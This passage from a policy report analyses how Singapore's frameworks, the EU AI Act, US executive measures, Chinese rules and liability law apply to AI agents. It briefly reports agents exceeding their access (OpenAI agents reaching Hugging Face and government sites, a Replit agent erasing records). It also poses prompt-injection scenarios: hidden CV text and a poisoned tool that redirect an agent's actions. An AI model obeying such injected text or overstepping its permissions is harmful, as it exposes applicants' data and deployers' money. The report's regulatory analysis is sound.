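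Most of the available signs of uptake come from Singapore, where the authorities have followed the framework with tools and trials. In July, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial firms published a design in which a checkpoint verifies that an agent's action is within its mandate and risk limits, and records it, before the agent carries out a financial task. Firms have tested the design in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, among other areas. It is a form of the per-request authorisation described earlier. Finance suits this control well because software can compare a payment's amount and recipient with a fixed rule, though investment advice is much harder to check this way.

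On 14 October, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee reports that it covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens, the decisions it makes and whether it respects its permissions. The kit therefore tests how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result was right. In principle, it would catch a travel assistant that books the correct flight after reading the user's whole mailbox. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, helped develop the kit.

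The same day, IMDA named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. Accreditation covers a tester's skill, record and finances, so it doesn't certify that any particular agent is safe. Some of the testers have ties to the framework. PwC and Knovel contributed case studies to the May revision, and a chief executive of Resaro praised the framework in the ministry's launch statement. People who know the framework well may make better testers, but they are less likely to report that following it didn't help. IMDA could reduce this risk by having testers publish how many agents fail and on which checks.

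These efforts involve dozens of organisations that chose to take part, so they are weak evidence of ordinary practice. Some habits described earlier, such as lending agents personal credentials and switching off permission checks, suggest that the controls are not widely used. Inspecting a random sample of organisations that run agents would measure uptake better. Inspectors could count how many have a complete list of their agents, how many have given each agent its own account and how many can stop an agent within a few minutes.

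Singapore's government considers its guidance unfinished. In October, the digital ministry said that existing guidelines apply to agents while it reviews its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The ministry had received no reports of an unsupervised agent attacking government systems. The government was considering stricter measures for the most dangerous applications (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*) and testing agents itself (CNA, 2026, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*). In early November, a minister told Parliament that officials were still developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

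## Legal duties and voluntary commitments that apply to agents

Singapore's officials are still deciding which safeguards to make compulsory, and India's committee chose to rely mostly on existing laws. Relying on existing laws works only if those laws require the controls. The EU's AI Act is a good test of whether existing law does so, because it is one of the most detailed AI laws.

### How the EU AI Act applies to agents

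The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It does not define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents need no category of their own, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the maker of the model therefore has one set of duties and the agent's provider, the company that puts it on the market, has another. The agent's deployer has lighter duties.

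Under the EU AI Act, an agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

Classification therefore depends much more on what an agent is for than on what it can do. A tool that can only sort job applications into two folders may well be high-risk, while Annex III does not cover Maria's procurement agent, which buys paper but could send £80,000 to a thief. In Nannini and colleagues' list of common agents, one that answers customers and issues refunds is normally subject only to data protection law and the Act's transparency rules, which require that people know they are dealing with AI. Classifying agents by purpose makes sense for an Act meant to protect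 health, safety and fundamental rights rather than company money, but it leaves most of the agents in earlier sections outside the Act's duties on oversight, logging and cyber security.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's underlying assumptions fit agents badly. Its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. Anthropic's experiment with an agent that ran a vending machine shows that risks can change with the setting, so testing an agent in one place can underestimate its risks in another. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

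### A general office agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a firm in Dublin buys a general office agent that can read email, edit documents and search the web. Aoife, the personnel manager, has 400 applications for one job. She tells the agent to choose the best 20 applicants for her to interview. Tomás is one of the 380 it does not choose.

Annex III includes systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so this use is high-risk. Aoife's interviews don't change that, because a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a person makes the final choice, as Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines assess systems made up of several agents as a whole, so splitting the work among agents wouldn't avoid the classification either. The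 Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as putting files in order, but not systems that profile people, and ranking applicants is profiling.

It is harder to say who has the provider's duties. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents' safety, assigns them to the agent's provider when an employee uses a general-purpose agent in this way. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), who has them depends on how the seller has described the agent.

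| How the seller describes the agent | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| As a tool for almost any office task, with no consistent limits | The seller |
| Its terms of service forbid hiring, but its advertisements show the agent ranking CVs | The seller |
| All its documents clearly exclude hiring | The Dublin firm, because it has changed the agent's purpose |

Many sellers would struggle to qualify for the last row. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose AI providers market their products for recruitment and personnel work, and that a clause in the terms of service may not be enough to undo the effect of that marketing.

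If the seller consistently excludes hiring, Aoife's one instruction may have made her employer a provider. The firm would then have to document and test a system that it didn't build and whose model it can't inspect, so in practice it would have to stop using the system for hiring. The seller could prevent much of this by having the harness block requests to rank applicants, which would also be better evidence of a real limit than any contract.

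The draft could make a very large number of office agents high-risk, although most of their users only want help with email. That fits poorly with the Commission's statement in the same document that the high-risk category is limited. *Boiling the Frog* suggests that the approach could even bring in all general-purpose models. This seems mistaken, since the Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build on them. The Commission still has a good reason for its approach, because if a disclaimer were enough, a company could sell recruitment software as an "office assistant" and avoid the Act. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

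### Oversight, logs and cyber security

Under Article 14 of the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A list of 20 names would not be enough for Aoife, because she couldn't see or override the rejections. The agent would have to let her open the other 380 applications, see why it ranked them low and put some back on the list. But the Act does not specify how many she must check, and Anthropic's experiment with coding testers suggests that she would catch fewer errors as the day went on.

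Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. A log that shows "application 212: rejected" might meet the requirement on a lenient reading, but it would be little use to Tomás, who has a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects him and of the main reasons for that decision. To give him that explanation, the firm would need much the same record as the council that refused Grace.

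Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security. It requires the system to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves, such as an applicant who adds "rank this candidate first" to a CV in white text. The Act sets no maximum success rate for such attacks, and the earlier tests showed how much that rate depends on whether the attacker can adapt. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should enforce an agent's privileges outside the model, much as IMDA advises for human approval.

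European standards bodies are turning these articles into technical standards, which they aimed to complete in late 2026. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally accepted is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Until the EU accepts these standards, providers have to interpret the Act's general wording themselves. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the Dublin firm could not use an agent that keeps adjusting its criteria for a good candidate based on its stored memory, unless someone can reconstruct each adjustment.

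A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the limits are lower for smaller firms.

### What the maker of the model owes

The company that makes the general-purpose model has duties even if nobody uses the model for anything high-risk. It must give those who build on the model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. If the model poses a systemic risk, the company must also test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

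These duties address agents more directly than Annex III does. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated as a systemic risk, and that its maker must consider its use in agents when managing risk. A model maker would therefore have to consider whether its agents might break into another company's servers. Finding out whether Aoife's agent treats Tomás fairly would fall to the agent's provider instead. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents widen existing gaps in what model makers, agent providers and deployers know about one another's work. The Commission calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary".

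### The dates after the 2026 changes

The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk duties. This gives Aoife's firm time to prepare. The main dates for agents are now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for agents that deal with people |
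| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

So the firm doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements on oversight, logging or cyber security when it screens applicants with an agent. Tomás is protected only by older law, above all the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

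Some systems will have even longer to comply, because the Act gives high-risk systems already on the market a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarify who benefits from it. Agents may lose this protection quickly, because developers often replace the underlying model, but a seller could argue that replacing the model does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An Irish council that used agents like those that refused Grace could therefore have more than three years left to comply.

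The Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues had warned that dividing enforcement between this office and national authorities could delay action against agents, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

### The US executive order of June 2026

The US federal government has so far relied on an executive order and a set of promises. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a framework under which AI companies can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the order imposes no mandatory licensing or clearance, so it does not bind the companies.

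The National Security Agency administers the framework's benchmarks, which are classified (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The framework itself was still not public in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). So nobody outside the process can tell whether the government tests how a model behaves as an agent or only how well it answers questions about hacking.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. After seeing this, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created a workable structure and should have made it mandatory. A mandatory system would at least give companies public rules that they could follow or challenge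 in court, whereas informal pressure gives the government influence without setting a standard for what a safe model has to do.

The part of the order that mentions agents directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a crime (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). This relies on existing criminal law, which works for a thief who sends an agent to steal customer records but fits the summer's incidents poorly. Computer crime offences generally require a person to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

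### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord's clearest commitment on agents is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

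The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and whether outsiders see the result |
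| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the full set of controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the meeting has to happen |

The commitment to hire an auditor is partly a concrete control, because a journalist could check on 1 January whether each company has done so. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and they will write those standards themselves. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rule on sandboxes without assessing whether the rule would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. Wheeler (2026) similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to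 define the scope of their own oversight.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Görgen points out that it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. It could still have indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking public promises. The commission would find it easier to prove that a company never hired an auditor than that its controls were inadequate. The accord covers only companies that develop models or supply the industry, so it doesn't apply to Aoife's firm or the many others that run agents.

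### Chinese rules that reach agents

China has binding rules on AI, but the main ones predate today's agents. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their systems generate for the public. They exclude companies that use such systems only internally, and they cover text and images much more than agents' actions, such as making payments or deleting files.

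China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 would give someone in Tomás's position more protection. If an automated decision has a major effect on a person, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that software made alone. China's advice against giving agents administrator rights, mentioned earlier, is only a recommendation.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot pay damages. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to refund him. Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and ordered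 it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal's reasoning applies at least as well to an agent, although the chatbot in this case only gave bad advice. If software had sold Moffatt the wrong ticket itself, the airline could hardly have claimed that someone else made the sale. The decision does not bind other courts, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal.

A business case involves more parties. Suppose an attacker compromises the delivery-date tool and gets Maria's procurement agent to send £80,000 to a false account. Her employer, which deployed the agent and chose its permissions, bears the loss first because it still owes the real supplier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises assuming that the deployer is liable unless a contract allocates liability differently. Maria, the user, would rarely have to pay for an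 honest mistake at work.

The employer could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, for example by proving that the developer promised to check every payment and didn't. Software contracts often cap such claims, sometimes at a year's fees. The tool provider may also be at fault if it ignored a known weakness, but the employer would have to prove that this weakness caused the payment. The provider would reply that no sensible buyer lets a delivery-date tool influence a payment account with no limit.

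In the hiring case, the software's seller could also be liable. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because Mobley alleged that employers had handed it part of their hiring decisions. The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated.

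### Whether agents need new liability rules

Two recent laws have changed the legal position slightly. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, including fault where the law requires it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. If a home assistant deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. The company whose records the Replit agent erased would have no claim, because those were work data.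 Tomás would have no claim either, because the directive doesn't cover the loss of a chance at a job.

People who want new rules emphasise how hard it is to prove a claim. Tomás doesn't know what the agent read, and the firm or its supplier holds the log. When a model maker, an agent provider, a deployer and several tools all contribute, each can blame another, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Supporters of stricter liability add that developers can fix a fault for every customer at once, so they should have a financial reason to do it.

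Opponents reply that ordinary law already works. Moffatt won with an ordinary negligence claim, without relying on an AI statute. Opponents also fear that deployers would be less careful with permissions if developers had to pay whenever an agent caused harm. An employer that gives an agent unlimited payment rights is better placed than the developer to prevent an £80,000 loss. Developers might also withdraw useful products or charge small firms more.

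The objection about permissions is a good argument against making developers pay for everything, but it doesn't solve the problem of proof. A narrower rule could address that problem by letting a court presume that an agent caused the harm if its operator can't produce a log of what it did. The operator would then have to disprove it. This would add little work for careful operators, because they need such logs anyway. The rule would not help people who never learn that an agent was involved, such as the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

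### One hidden instruction under two kinds of rule

Suppose one of the 400 applicants hides an instruction in a CV that makes Aoife's agent email all the applications to a stranger. Article 15 will cover this risk from December 2027, in binding but general terms. The US incident practices of October include a more precise measure against it, the strict list of permitted destinations, but adopting it is voluntary.

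Authorities enforcing Article 15 will be able to demand documents, test the system, order the provider to correct or withdraw it, and fine the company. But they must first show that the protection was inadequate, and the provider can correctly answer that no current model resists every injection. A list of permitted destinations would be easier to check, because an inspector could test it in minutes with one attempt to reach a forbidden address. However, providers are not required to adopt such a list, so the inspector could do nothing if it failed to block the attempt.

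Tomás would get little money from either the AI Act or the US practices. The Act lets him complain to the authorities but gives him no right to compensation, so he would have to rely on the GDPR for that. The US practices give him no rights, but they could help his case in the way Wallsten and Oh Lam expect, because his lawyer could point to a cheap, well-known precaution that the firm ignored.

If the unfinished European cyber security standard required providers to block every destination that a screening agent doesn't need, an inspector would have both the power to act and a simple test to apply. Aoife could also ask the seller for the test result before buying the agent.
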